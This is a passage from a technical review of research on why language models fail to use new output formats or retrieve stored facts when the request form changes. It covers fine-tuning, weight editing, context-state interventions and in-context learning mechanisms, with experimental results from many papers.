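Models with more pretraining may be better at telling requests apart. Sun and Dredze tested fine-tuned versions of early OLMo checkpoints and found that results depended heavily on whether the prompt had the same layout as in training. For later checkpoints and for Llama-3-8B, a plain instruction worked about as well as the training layout. The test varied the form of the request, not the output format, but the result is consistent with the toy example in which a model that already responds to requests suffers less from the same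 training.

### Updating the weights while the model reads

Some newer methods change a model's weights after deployment, without a separate round of fine-tuning. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested one that takes gradient steps on text as the model reads it. The method uses the ordinary next-token loss, so by the argument above, it should have the same fault.

Saka trained a model with 27 billion weights on a hundred facts, twenty times each. When the test questions were reworded but kept the plain question-and-answer layout of the training text, the model recalled 78% of the facts. When the same questions went through the model's chat template, the standard layout for conversations, it recalled 30%. It could answer 80% in the chat layout when the prompt included the fact, so the layout itself didn't prevent it from answering. The model had stored the facts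 but could recall them mostly in the layout used for training. Facts can also be tied to their wording, which is a separate problem.

The updates also damaged output formats. After Saka wrote thirty facts into a smaller model, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Formatting errors accounted for 24 of the 38 points lost, as 94 of 200 answers lacked the marker that the scoring program requires. Under lenient scoring, which accepts answers without the marker, the score still fell from 86% to 72%, so the model's reasoning also got worse.

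Saka then compared two ways to teach a model a rule for sorting triples of whole numbers. After training on the text of the rule, the model could recite it perfectly but applied it no better than chance. The other method, context distillation, trained the model on its own judgments of some cases, made with the rule in its prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distilled model scored 0.86, compared with 0.88 when the rule was in the prompt.

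Distillation also changed the GSM8K score by no more than 1.5 points, although it changed the weights by a larger relative amount than training on the thirty facts had. The comparison is loose because it sets one rule in one model against thirty facts in a smaller model, but it suggests that what the loss trains the model to do matters more than how far the weights move.

Stronger training brought back a version of the original fault. With correct labels and a higher learning rate, a model learned its rule almost perfectly, scoring 0.995, but its score for following a different rule in the prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.59. Like the toy model with a high *b*, it had become more likely to do what it was trained to do even when the prompt specified something else.

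### Editing the weights directly

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) studied weight edits made without gradient descent. They gave a frontier model, such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, sixteen examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and access to the weights of a much smaller model. The frontier model had to edit those weights so that the small model could do the task without examples in its prompt. The test prompts all had the layout "Input: …" followed by "Output:".

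In many of the edits, the editor set one unit in the small model to detect the prompt's layout and respond by adding a vector that steered the model towards the task. In the edits of this kind that worked, the unit's median activation was 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on other tasks with the same layout, and 0.00 on ordinary text, so it was evidently detecting the layout more than the task.

These edits were accurate in the original layout but much less so when the layout changed. Fable 5.1's edits averaged 88.5% in the original layout and 13% in a question-and-answer layout. The unedited model with sixteen examples in its prompt scored about 89% in both. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples also lost accuracy, but less of it, with LoRA falling from 87.9% to about 60%.

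Even one correct example in the prompt lowered the accuracy of every edited model by 5 to 18 points, and accuracy recovered only with further examples. Skianis and Likas attribute the drop to a change in the final-token state, the small model's internal activation at the last token of the prompt. An example earlier in the prompt shifts that activation, so a detector fitted to prompts without examples no longer matches it well.

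This is almost the opposite of format specialisation, which led the tuned mT5 model to use its training format where it shouldn't. The edited models failed to use what they had learned when it was needed. The switch limits the edit's reach, but it also keeps the model from getting much worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts such text, rose from 17 to 47 when the researchers used a simple script to add the vector without a switch, but hardly changed with the switch.

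An editor can make its edits work in more layouts if it is told which ones to cover. When Skianis and Likas told GPT-6 Astra that they would score its edits on four layouts, average accuracy on those layouts rose from 32% to 78%. On five layouts they hadn't mentioned, average accuracy was 21%, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning and far below the 80% that the unedited model achieved with examples in its prompt.

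Neither fault fully explains the XML results. Bennett and colleagues' in-context and retrieval systems almost never adopted XML even without fine-tuning, when there was no new training format to overuse and no edit to misfire. Their neural memory adopted XML much more often even though it was trained with a cross-entropy loss, so a loss that allows a model to specialise in its training formats does not force it to do so.

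## Why can a model give a fact in one form and not in another?

A model may know a fact but be unable to give it in the form requested. Most of the evidence on this concerns request forms, such as a statement or a list entry, and answer types, such as free text or a filled-in blank. Very little concerns wrappers like `<reply>` tags.

A model writes the wrapper before the content, so a new output format can change the text just before the answer. The answer follows the word "in" in "Angola is located in Africa", but it follows a tag in `<reply>Africa</reply>`. If retrieving a fact depends on the words immediately before it, a new wrapper could cause a wrong answer even when the model follows the format perfectly. In terms of the two-part loss, P(f | x) would be high and P(a | f, x) would be low.

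### Storing a fact and retrieving it

A model has stored a fact if it can produce the fact under some conditions without seeing it in the prompt. It can retrieve the fact through a given form of request if that form leads to the right answer. A model that fails on one form may therefore still have the fact in its weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can store facts and still fail to give most of them when asked. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one biography per person and the six facts always in the same order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people. The models could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. When each person had five biographies with different wording and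 order, the models answered 96.6% correctly.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier for the employer was about 2% accurate until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birthday and the university, and a question that gives only the person's name lacks that text. With varied biographies, the classifier could predict the employer as soon as the person's name had appeared.

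In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that their models were good at giving a stored attribute but poor at classifying it as even or odd. Classification requires an extra step, so failing at it is weaker evidence of a retrieval problem.

### Teaching the request form before the fact

A model may fail on a new request form because it learned the fact only weakly, or because it learned the fact well but not how to retrieve it through that form. Jang and colleagues separated these explanations by training two copies of a model in two stages. Most of their experiments used Pythia-410M, a small model with 410 million weights, and made-up country-capital pairs.

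1. In the first stage, both copies learned 1,000 capitals. One copy, the statement-only model, saw them only in sentences such as "The capital of A is B." The other, the five-form model, saw the same facts as statements, questions, dialogues, key–value lines ("Capital of A: B.") and commands ("Name the capital of A: B.").
2. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new capitals from identical text, which gave each fact only as a statement.

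Jang and colleagues then tested both models on 300 of the new facts in eight request forms. These are the averages over eight training runs:

| Request | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" (the training form) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5% | 88.5% |
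| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both models learned the new facts equally well, as far as the researchers could measure. But the statement-only model never completed the list entry "- Capital of X:", while the five-form model nearly always did. The second stage was the same for both, so the difference must come from what they learned before they learned the new facts.

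Weak learning is a poor explanation for the statement-only model's score of zero on the list entry. When Jang and colleagues trained the model on the new facts for four times as long, it still scored exactly zero in every run.

The facts in the first stage didn't have to be true. In one variant, the researchers paired every country with another country's capital and wrote the pairs as key–value lines. That model later scored 63.9% on list entries for the new, correct facts. Another model, which learned currencies instead of capitals in the first stage, scored 90.0%. The models evidently carried over a way of responding to the request form rather than knowledge about the countries.

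However, this transfer was narrow. All four extra forms in the first stage have a colon right before the answer, and the list entry differs from the key–value line "Capital of X:" only by a dash. The statement-only model never saw a capital follow a colon in either stage. Much of what the five-form model learned may therefore be that a capital can follow "X:" as well as "X is".

The exceptions are consistent with that interpretation. "X's capital is" and "X capital:" share no two-token sequence with any form in the first stage, and the five-form model did poorly on both. It also did worse than the statement-only model on "The city that is the capital of X is", a paraphrase of the training sentence. In terms of the output-format tests, success on the list entry is more like handling a new key than handling a new format type.

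### The words just before the answer

Jang and colleagues examined this dependence more closely with sixteen request forms that they fixed in advance. For each form, they counted how many tokens right before the answer matched the end of "The capital of X is". The statement-only model's average accuracy was 2% with one matching token, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four.

The result depends on meaning as well as on the number of matching tokens. "- Capital of X is" and "The seat of government of X is" both match the last three tokens, but the model scored 94.8% on the first and 35.9% on the second. Text further back had little effect. Adding an unrelated thirty-token passage before the request did not change which forms succeeded.

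These results point to the context state, the model's internal activation at the last position before the answer begins. The researchers tested whether it controls retrieval by swapping it between requests:

1. They ran the statement-only model on "The capital of X is" and saved its context state at one layer.
2. They ran the same model on "- Capital of X:" and put the saved state in place of the one at the colon.
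3. They let the model continue from there and write its answer.

The swap raised accuracy on the list entry from 0% to 96.3%. Putting the list entry's state into the statement instead cut accuracy there from 99.7% to 2.3%. Neither a random state of the same size nor a swap at the country's name restored any accuracy on the list entry.

To test whether the saved state simply contained the answer, Jang and colleagues took the state from a statement about a different country. The model still gave the right capital for the country in the list entry 95.1% of the time, and 94.6% of the time even when the state came from a request about a currency. The state must therefore carry something more general, which lets the model use what it has stored about the country in the prompt.

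By the sixth layer, the swap does more than replace the colon with "is". At the model's input, that is all it does, and rewriting the list entry to end in "is" works about as well as the swap. At the fourth layer, a state from the irrelevant prompt "The weather today is" still gave 73.4%, so most of the effect there comes from the last word. At the sixth layer, that state gave only 1.8%, while states from requests about a country gave 70% to 78%, so the model had by then combined the last word with the rest of the request.

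Much of the effect comes from one direction, a single pattern of change in the activations. The researchers found it by comparing the context states for "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", neither of which mentions capitals. Adding this direction to the list entry's context state raised accuracy from 0% to 92.1%. When they removed it from the full difference between statements and list entries, the remainder restored only 1.0%.

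### Changing the state during training

The swaps show that the context state controls retrieval once a model has learned a fact. Jang and colleagues also tested whether the state during learning affects later retrieval. After the first stage, they trained the statement-only model on the usual statements about new capitals. As the model processed most of these statements, they shifted its context state towards the average state for a list entry, a key–value line or a question. They didn't change the text, and they stopped shifting the state once training ended.

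The model could then complete "The capital of X:" 94.3% of the time, up from 2.4%, although the shifts were calculated from other forms. It still completed the ordinary statement 99.5% of the time. Random shifts of the same size gave only 10.0%, so the direction of the shift matters. But the test form and the three forms used to calculate the shifts all end in a colon, so this is again transfer to a similar form.

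The weight edits described in the previous section had a similar weakness because they also depended on the activation at the last token of the prompt.

A wrapper also changes the text just before the answer. A model that has learned capitals only from statements might fail to name one after `<reply>`, just as it can after a colon. Jang and colleagues didn't test wrappers, but a simple test would be to start the model's answer with the tag and check whether the right capital follows. Because the test supplies the format, a wrong answer would be a failure to retrieve the content.

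### Facts that come from longer texts

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that internal states matter. They repeated the biography experiment with 10,000 invented people, using models with about 3 to 4 billion weights. They trained one version of each model on all the biographies and then on questions about half of the people, and the other version on both kinds of text mixed together.

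Llama-3.2-3B answered 35.9% of questions about the remaining people after two-stage training and 74.7% after mixed training. Both versions could still complete at least 97% of the facts in the biographies, so they differed mainly in how well they retrieved the facts to answer questions. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before a fact in a biography with its state when asked about the same fact. The model usually failed to answer when the similarity between the two states was below a certain level. For one of the six attributes, 76% of the facts were above that level after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training.

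A mismatch between states can also have causes other than the layout of the question. In a shorter version of the work from 2026, Zhang and colleagues cut each biography down to the one sentence containing the fact, and the mismatch almost disappeared, even in the model with two-stage training. That model had answered 78.9% of questions about the birth date, which always came first in the biography, but only 16.4% about the employer, which came fifth. The main problem seems to have been the other facts that came before the employer, as the classifiers in the earlier biography experiment also suggested.

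This may explain why an order of training that did badly on biographies worked in another experiment. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) first had a model with 1.5 billion weights memorise bare pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary prompts to teach it what the symbol meant. For a set of 100 facts about authors, fine-tuning on one fact with one prompt was enough for the model to score about 75% on ten prompts it had not seen. These facts had no long text in front of them, so the model could hardly tie them to anything but the name and the symbol.

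More repetition also helped. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on fifty facts, accuracy on the new prompts was 35% after three earlier passes through the pairs and 98% after ten. This doesn't contradict the zero that Jang and colleagues found after longer training. Repetition alone may not enable a model to give a fact in response to a new form of request, but it can make the fact easier to retrieve once the model has learned that form.

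### Training formats against tests in Gemini 1.5

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) studied the match between training and testing in much larger models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on chats in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic, and another model matched the replies to the right tones 96.3% of the time. When they fine-tuned it on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, it correctly answered only 11% of questions about those events.

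The tone test used the same kind of chat as the training, while the test of facts switched from articles to questions. The articles also contained far more information than a tone does, and much of it was numerical. Because of these differences, the results don't establish that fine-tuning is good for style and bad for facts, though developers often interpret such results that way.

To separate these factors, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned nearly 700 models and gave each one six tests. The training data came in five formats:

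- single questions with answers
- questions and answers inside longer conversations
- role-play, in which the model answers as the person the fact is about
- Wikipedia-style articles
- reasoning problems that use the fact in an intermediate step.

The tests were direct questions, conversational questions, role-play questions, filling in a blank in an article, completing a sentence from an article, and reasoning problems. The researchers kept the amount of text per fact about the same in every format. They used only test items that a model answered correctly in all five attempts when the information was in its prompt, so a fine-tuned model's failure was unlikely to mean that the task was too hard. This selection removed in-context learning's failures, so the grid doesn't measure how often in-context learning fails.

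Accuracy was generally highest when the training format resembled the test format. For example, models trained on reasoning problems did best on reasoning problems but worse than other models on direct questions. The pattern held for both the larger and the smaller Gemini model, and for both numerical and non-numerical facts.

Similarity between the training and test formats did not explain all the results, though. Models trained on articles did poorly on direct questions, and even on the two article tests they did worse than models trained on question–answer pairs. If only similarity mattered, training on articles should have been the best preparation for completing an article.

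Part of the reason may be that filling in a blank is more like answering a question than reading an article, since both tasks require one specific fact. This explains sentence completion less well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retrieving a fact directly when they learned it from the middle of a long document, which would fit the results on biographies. A question–answer pair, by contrast, trains the model to produce the fact from little more than the name of its subject.

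In every format, accuracy was also lower for numerical facts than for other kinds, and it fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion. Accuracy differed little between facts about the real world and facts about a character the model was supposed to play. This undermines the idea that fine-tuning can teach a model how to behave but not what is true.

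The output format used in training can also affect whether a model retains the facts in its training data. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (2025) compared fine-tuning tasks that exposed models to the same facts. Models retained 48% of the facts after training to answer questions or fill in blanks, but only 20% after training to convert text to JSON and 17% after training to translate it. A likely reason is that the last two tasks put the facts in the input, so a model can lower its loss by copying or translating them without learning to recall them.

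### What small models and invented facts can tell us

Invented facts are useful because a model can't have seen them in pretraining. If Jang and colleagues had used real capitals, the statement-only model might have completed the list entry from what it learned in pretraining, and we would have learned little from the two stages. But the training is unnatural, because each new fact appeared about eleven times in the same wording, whereas a real capital turns up in sentences, tables, lists and quiz questions. The score of zero on list entries shows that a model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it in a closely related form, but not how often this happens with ordinary facts.

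Results from other small models also vary a good deal. These are the scores on the list entry when Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment:

| Model | Weights | Statement-only | Five-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.4 billion | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 4.0% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 1 billion | 4.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 60.3% | 99.7% |

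Qwen is barely larger than Pythia-1.4B, so size is unlikely to explain its much higher starting score. Its pretraining may already have taught it to treat a colon and "is" as similar cues. The results for birth years also fit this explanation. When it learned five kinds of fact together, even the statement-only Pythia-410M model gave a birth year in a list entry 34.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for capitals. Jang and colleagues note that years come more readily after a colon.

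Qwen also relied less on the single direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the full difference between the two states, the remainder still gave 94.4% on list entries. Random shifts during training raised Qwen's score on "The capital of X:" from 48.2% to 72.2%, so some of the benefit came from varying the state in any direction. We should therefore expect a weaker effect in today's leading models, which have had far more pretraining and much more training on varied requests.

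The context state also doesn't explain every failure to use a stored fact. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models pairs of facts, such as which gene an embryo expresses and which drug targets that gene, then asked questions that required both. Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the individual biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the questions that combined them.

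Copying the model's internal state at the name in the question from one layer to another raised that score to 50.4%. This is an upper limit because the researchers used whichever layers worked best. It also involves a different position from the one in the capitals experiment, where changing the state at the country's name did nothing. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model had stored the facts in layers where its reasoning could not use them. This is a different problem from an unfamiliar request form, although in both cases the model appears not to know the fact.

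Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the gap between storage and retrieval in much larger models, using 2,150 real facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without reasoning first.

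A change of wording alone would probably not cause a gap this large. A fact counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered four questions about it, two of which reversed the relation by giving the original answer and asking for the subject. The storage test was also lenient, because a passage of about a hundred words gives a model many more cues than a short question.

When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning may sometimes help by letting the model restate the question in a more familiar form before answering. Calderon and colleagues also found that the models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to write the answer, but not when they could choose it from four options.

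## How does a prompt carry a new format, and when does it fail?

With in-context learning, a model can pick up a new format only by processing its prompt. Models usually answer in the new format when the prompt contains several earlier answers that use it. They do so much less reliably when the format appears elsewhere in the prompt, as in the XML test.

### Copying a repeated pattern

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "Japan: `<reply>Asia</reply>`" and "Peru: `<reply>South America</reply>`", followed by "Angola:". A model could produce the opening tag just by copying the `<reply>` that followed both earlier colons.

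Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one position in the text to another, can learn to copy a format from the prompt. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the induction head, which predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Suppose each example in a prompt has `<reply>` after a colon. An earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each token, so each `<reply>` carries a record of the colon before it. At the final colon, a later layer finds the tokens that came after a colon and copies them.

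*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching these heads off left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicting artificial token sequences no better than chance, and made a model with 3 billion weights much worse at the task. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

Copying exact tokens can't produce the whole answer, though. After the opening tag, copying would produce "Asia" or "South America", so the model has to get "Africa" from what it knows about Angola. The closing tag is also harder to copy because "Africa" hasn't appeared before, so the model has to match on something more general, such as the end of a continent's name.

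*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces this more general kind of matching in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The prompts paired sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after a pleasant sentence and "bar" after an unpleasant one. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. When the model reaches a new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers attend to the labels of earlier sentences in the same class and copy them.

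These heads copy labels only after a label has appeared twice in the prompt. Otherwise, they attend to the start of the prompt and don't favour any label. If wrappers work the same way, one example may not be enough to set a format. However, Gao and Gao studied only labels and did not include instructions.

Models can also follow examples too closely. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models ranked "dog" above "cat" at most 12% of the time. In one Llama model, the middle layers favoured the right answer almost every time, but the later layers overrode it. When Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, the four models tested gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. The labels in a prompt can therefore limit a model's output even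 when its middle layers favour the right answer.

### Inferring which pattern the examples share

In-context learning can also be described as inference. The model starts with some expectation about which task *t* and output format *f* a text involves, and each example shifts that expectation. By Bayes' rule, after examples with inputs xₙ and answers yₙ,

P(t, f | examples) ∝ P(t, f) × Πₙ P(yₙ | xₙ, t, f)

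The first factor is the prior, which comes from training. The product measures how well a given task and format account for the examples. If the task is clear and only two formats are in question, taking logarithms gives a sum:

log odds = log prior odds + Σₙ log [P(yₙ | xₙ, f₁) / P(yₙ | xₙ, f₂)]

In an invented example, a model initially gives a 1% chance that the pattern is XML and a 99% chance that it is bare words. An answer in XML is nine times as likely if the pattern is XML as if it is bare words.

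| XML examples so far | Odds of XML to bare word | Probability of XML |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 : 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 : 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 : 99 | 88% |
| 4 | 6,561 : 99 | 99% |

The log odds of XML start at −4.6 and each example adds 2.2, so XML becomes the likelier format at the third example. If XML had started with a one in 10,000 chance, it would have become likelier at the fifth.

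*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tests an additive model of this kind, with an extra term for direct changes to a language model's activations. The additive model's predictions of how many examples it takes to switch between two concepts correlated at 0.97 with the observed numbers.

An example helps only if the competing patterns predict different answers for it. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?". Tokyo and Paris are both capitals and largest cities, so the answer could be Washington or New York. Adding "Australia → Sydney" would point to New York, because Sydney is Australia's largest city but not its capital. In one of the paper's tests, a model had to name the sport associated with a country. With eight examples that clearly pointed to one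 rule, Qwen3-235B was right 60% of the time, compared with 20% when the examples fitted several rules.

The same ambiguity affects formats. If every example uses `<reply>`, the examples fit both the rule "use this tag" and the rule "use the tag in the latest document".

Liu argues that the nonsense labels are evidence against the Bayesian account, because a learner should treat a random mixture of words as uninformative and go back to answering "dog". This rules out a learner that considers only meaningful tasks, but one that also considered the pattern "answer with one of these five words" would behave much as Liu's models did. The Bayesian account is therefore hard to refute unless we specify in advance which patterns the model considers.

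### Output templates spread across the examples

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, looked for the place where a model holds the pattern it has inferred. They used eight simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals ("cat" becomes "CAT") or repeating it ("cat" becomes "cat cat"), with five examples per prompt. Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To test whether the capitals pattern could replace the repetition pattern, they took these steps:

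1. They ran the model on ten capitals prompts and averaged its internal activations at each position.
2. They ran it on a repetition prompt and replaced the activations at chosen positions with those averages.
3. They counted how often the model now put the new word in capitals instead of repeating it.

The replacements below were at the eighth of the model's 28 layers, except for the single position, which they tried at every layer.

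| Activations replaced | Capitals instead of repetition |
|---|---|
| One position | 0% |
| All the example inputs | 0% |
| All the example outputs | 94% |
| All the example inputs and outputs | 96% |

A simple classifier could identify the task perfectly from the activation at the last token of the examples, yet replacing that activation did not change which task the model performed. Replacing the activations at only some of the example outputs also had little effect. Averaged over three pairs of tasks, transfer was 1% with seven output positions replaced, 10% with ten, and 90% with all of them (usually about nineteen). The model seems to draw on every example answer, so the unchanged answers outweigh a few replaced ones.

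The success rate of the same replacement fell from 96% at layer 8 to 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16, by which point the model had apparently passed the pattern on to later positions. In smaller tests of ten trials per model, the best layer was again about 30% of the way through the model, and transfer there was 90% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 60% for Llama-3.2-1B and 40% for Gemma-2-2B.

A single position might still be able to carry the pattern. Cheng and Zhang tried the last token of the examples, the separator after it and the first token of the new input, but not the last position before the answer, where Jang and colleagues' swap restored the retrieval of capitals. An activation there may well combine information from all the examples.

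High transfer was also rare. The average over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Cheng and Zhang attribute this to the output format, and tested pairs that differ in little else:

| Pattern inserted | Pattern replaced | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" or "negative" | "good" or "bad" | 100% |
| "cat cat" | "cat, cat" | 90% |
| "positive" or "negative" | "+" or "−" | 55% |
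| "CAT" | "CAT." | 0% |
| a word's length as "5" | a word's length as "five" | 0% |

A full stop blocked transfer, which should not have happened if the model had stored only the abstract operation. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the example answers carry an output template, such as "one word" or "word, separator, word", and that transfer requires compatible templates.

The evidence that the answers carry the pattern is stronger than the evidence about compatibility. "CAT" and "cat cat" have different numbers of words, yet the capitals pattern replaced the repetition pattern 96% of the time. The repetition pattern replaced the capitals pattern 0% of the time. Cheng and Zhang suggest that a general template can replace a specific one but not the reverse, though they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. Without an independent measure of compatibility,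 we can't use compatibility to predict whether a model that has seen JSON examples could switch to XML.

### Unfamiliar instructions alongside the examples

Prompts often combine examples with instructions, and an instruction may be worded in a way that is new to the model. Tong and colleagues ask when adding examples can make up for unfamiliar wording. They use "prompt format" to mean the way instructions are arranged among examples, so the term refers to the structure of the request rather than the form of the answer.

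They call an instruction supported if pretraining ever paired it with the intended task. Familiar words can still make an unsupported instruction. For example, "revert" means "reply" in Indian English, but a model may have met it mostly in code, where it means "undo". Tong and colleagues distinguish seven arrangements, which this table groups into five:

| Instructions in the prompt | Does the prediction converge on the right answer as examples are added? |
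|---|---|
| One supported instruction, given once or repeated | Yes |
| A different supported instruction with each example | Yes, and the paraphrases may add evidence |
| One unsupported instruction, given once or repeated | Yes, under an extra assumption |
| A supported instruction with scattered typos | Only if the evidence grows faster than the harm from the typos |
| A different unsupported instruction with each example | Only under the same condition, which is harder to meet |

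If each example adds α to the log odds of the right task and one unfamiliar instruction subtracts a fixed amount *C*, the log odds after *N* examples are α*N* − *C*. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−α*N* + *C*), so enough examples will always outweigh the instruction. Repeating the instruction doesn't increase *C*, because the copies contain no new information.

If each example has its own unfamiliar instruction, the penalties also add up, and the balance is αN − (c₁ + … + c_N). With α = 2.2, three examples are enough to outweigh a single penalty of 5. A penalty of 1.5 per example slows convergence but doesn't prevent it, while a penalty of 2.5 makes the balance worse with every example.

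The extra assumption is that how the model handles familiar instructions extends smoothly to the unfamiliar one. Pretraining data can't guarantee this because they never pair that instruction with the task. A real model may also differ from the ideal learner in the theory, and more examples may not remove the resulting error.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) reaches similar conclusions. It proves that an instruction's influence vanishes as consistent examples accumulate, and that examples that are inconsistent or vary in format can stop a model from identifying the task.

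To test the theory, Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B between 1 and 50 examples of three-digit addition, all with correct sums. The sign in the examples was always plus, always multiplication, or chosen at random from multiplication, division and minus. They tracked how much the probability of each correct digit changed as they added examples.

The probabilities barely changed when the examples used plus signs. When the examples always used a multiplication sign instead, the probabilities changed a lot at first, then settled as the model identified the task. When the signs were random, the probabilities still fluctuated even with many examples. This fits the theory, but the test used only one sum as its question and measured stability rather than accuracy. Pretraining may also have paired a multiplication sign with addition.

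The theory suggests that a model may be able to follow an unusual format instruction if the instruction stays the same and the prompt has enough examples that follow it. Bennett and colleagues' in-context prompt has no such examples, so it gives the model no evidence to outweigh the disadvantage of an unfamiliar instruction.

### Demonstrated, described or displayed

A prompt can convey XML in at least three ways, which require different things of the model.

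| How the prompt gives the format | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers demonstrate it | Several questions with answers such as `<reply>Asia</reply>` | Continue the pattern |
| An instruction describes it | "Put every answer inside reply tags" | Turn the description into a template and use it |
| A document displays it | A list of facts in XML, with an instruction to reuse its formatting | Separate the template from the facts, then use it in answers |

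Most of the research above concerns formats that earlier answers demonstrate. When they do, the tag has already appeared at the start of an answer, where the model now needs it, so the model can produce it by simple copying. The example answers can also carry the template.

Copying helps much less when the prompt shows a format inside a document instead of in example answers. The XML tags are in the document, so an attention head that copies what followed earlier questions won't pick them up. The model has to use the instruction to apply the document's layout to its own answers.

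The rest of the prompt may make this harder. The in-context prompt that Bennett and colleagues chose for their main comparison begins with two worked examples of following instructions about facts and refusals. All seven answers in them are bare text. Neither example includes a format instruction, so these answers are not evidence of how to follow one. A mechanism that copies the form of earlier answers can't take that into account, and in the invented calculation above, seven bare answers would lower the log odds of XML by 15.4.

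Bennett and colleagues tried five prompts. The untuned model's format accuracy was zero with every prompt, so they chose among the prompts using the other scores. The result is weak evidence of what the best possible prompt could do. A fairer test would add a worked example in which a JSON document comes with a format instruction and is followed by answers in JSON. The example would demonstrate the rule without revealing the XML template.

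Their memory-agent system comes closer to this. A language model writes a note to use in place of each incoming document, and for a format instruction the note is supposed to describe the template in words. The question-answering prompt explains how to follow such a note and includes three worked answers in `<reply>` tags, but the system still scored zero on XML.

That result weakens the explanation that failures occur only because the prompt shows the format without describing it. However, the model wrote the notes itself, so it may have described some templates badly. Every question also asked for "only one word", which competes with the note. Do and colleagues found that models followed requests for `<ANSWER>` tags fairly well, so a description in words can work when nothing else in the prompt conflicts with it.

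The request for one word can't always stop a system from using a format either. Bennett and colleagues' fine-tuned in-context and retrieval systems received the same questions and still used the formats from their training data perfectly. They had evidently learned to wrap the one word, but only in the notations they had been trained on.

A model can fail to follow a demonstrated format if it has strong habits and the prompt has only one example. In *Open-domain Implicit Format Control for Large Language Model Generation*, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave chat models one question with its answer and asked them to answer another question in the closest possible format. Another language model scored the match from 0 to 1. A model with 7 billion weights scored 0.62 on one set of formats and 0.71 on another, often ignoring the example and using formats from its earlier fine-tuning. Further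 training on such prompts raised the scores to 0.91 and 0.86. These are older models, and a format score from another model is less exact than a check for tags, but the failure fits the formula's prediction for a strong prior with little evidence against it.

Whether a model can follow a format shown in examples also depends on its training. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on artificial text about 256 subjects, each with eight kinds of attribute. The filler words before an attribute indicated its type, much as "is in" suggests a country. The model learned the facts but failed almost completely on prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the examples are the only clue that the next word should be a country.

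The researchers then fine-tuned the model on half of the subjects, using text with filler too short to identify the attribute reliably. The model could now answer the bare pairs, even for subjects left out of the fine-tuning. It already had the facts and learned to infer from the examples which fact to give.

Pretraining data contains many lists and tables, which probably give large language models plenty of practice at continuing a repeated pattern. It probably contains far fewer texts in which someone learns that only a document's layout matters and uses that layout to answer unrelated questions. A model could therefore be excellent at continuing a pattern and poor at applying a layout to unrelated questions, even when both prompts contain the same XML tags.

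### When retrieval has to find the format

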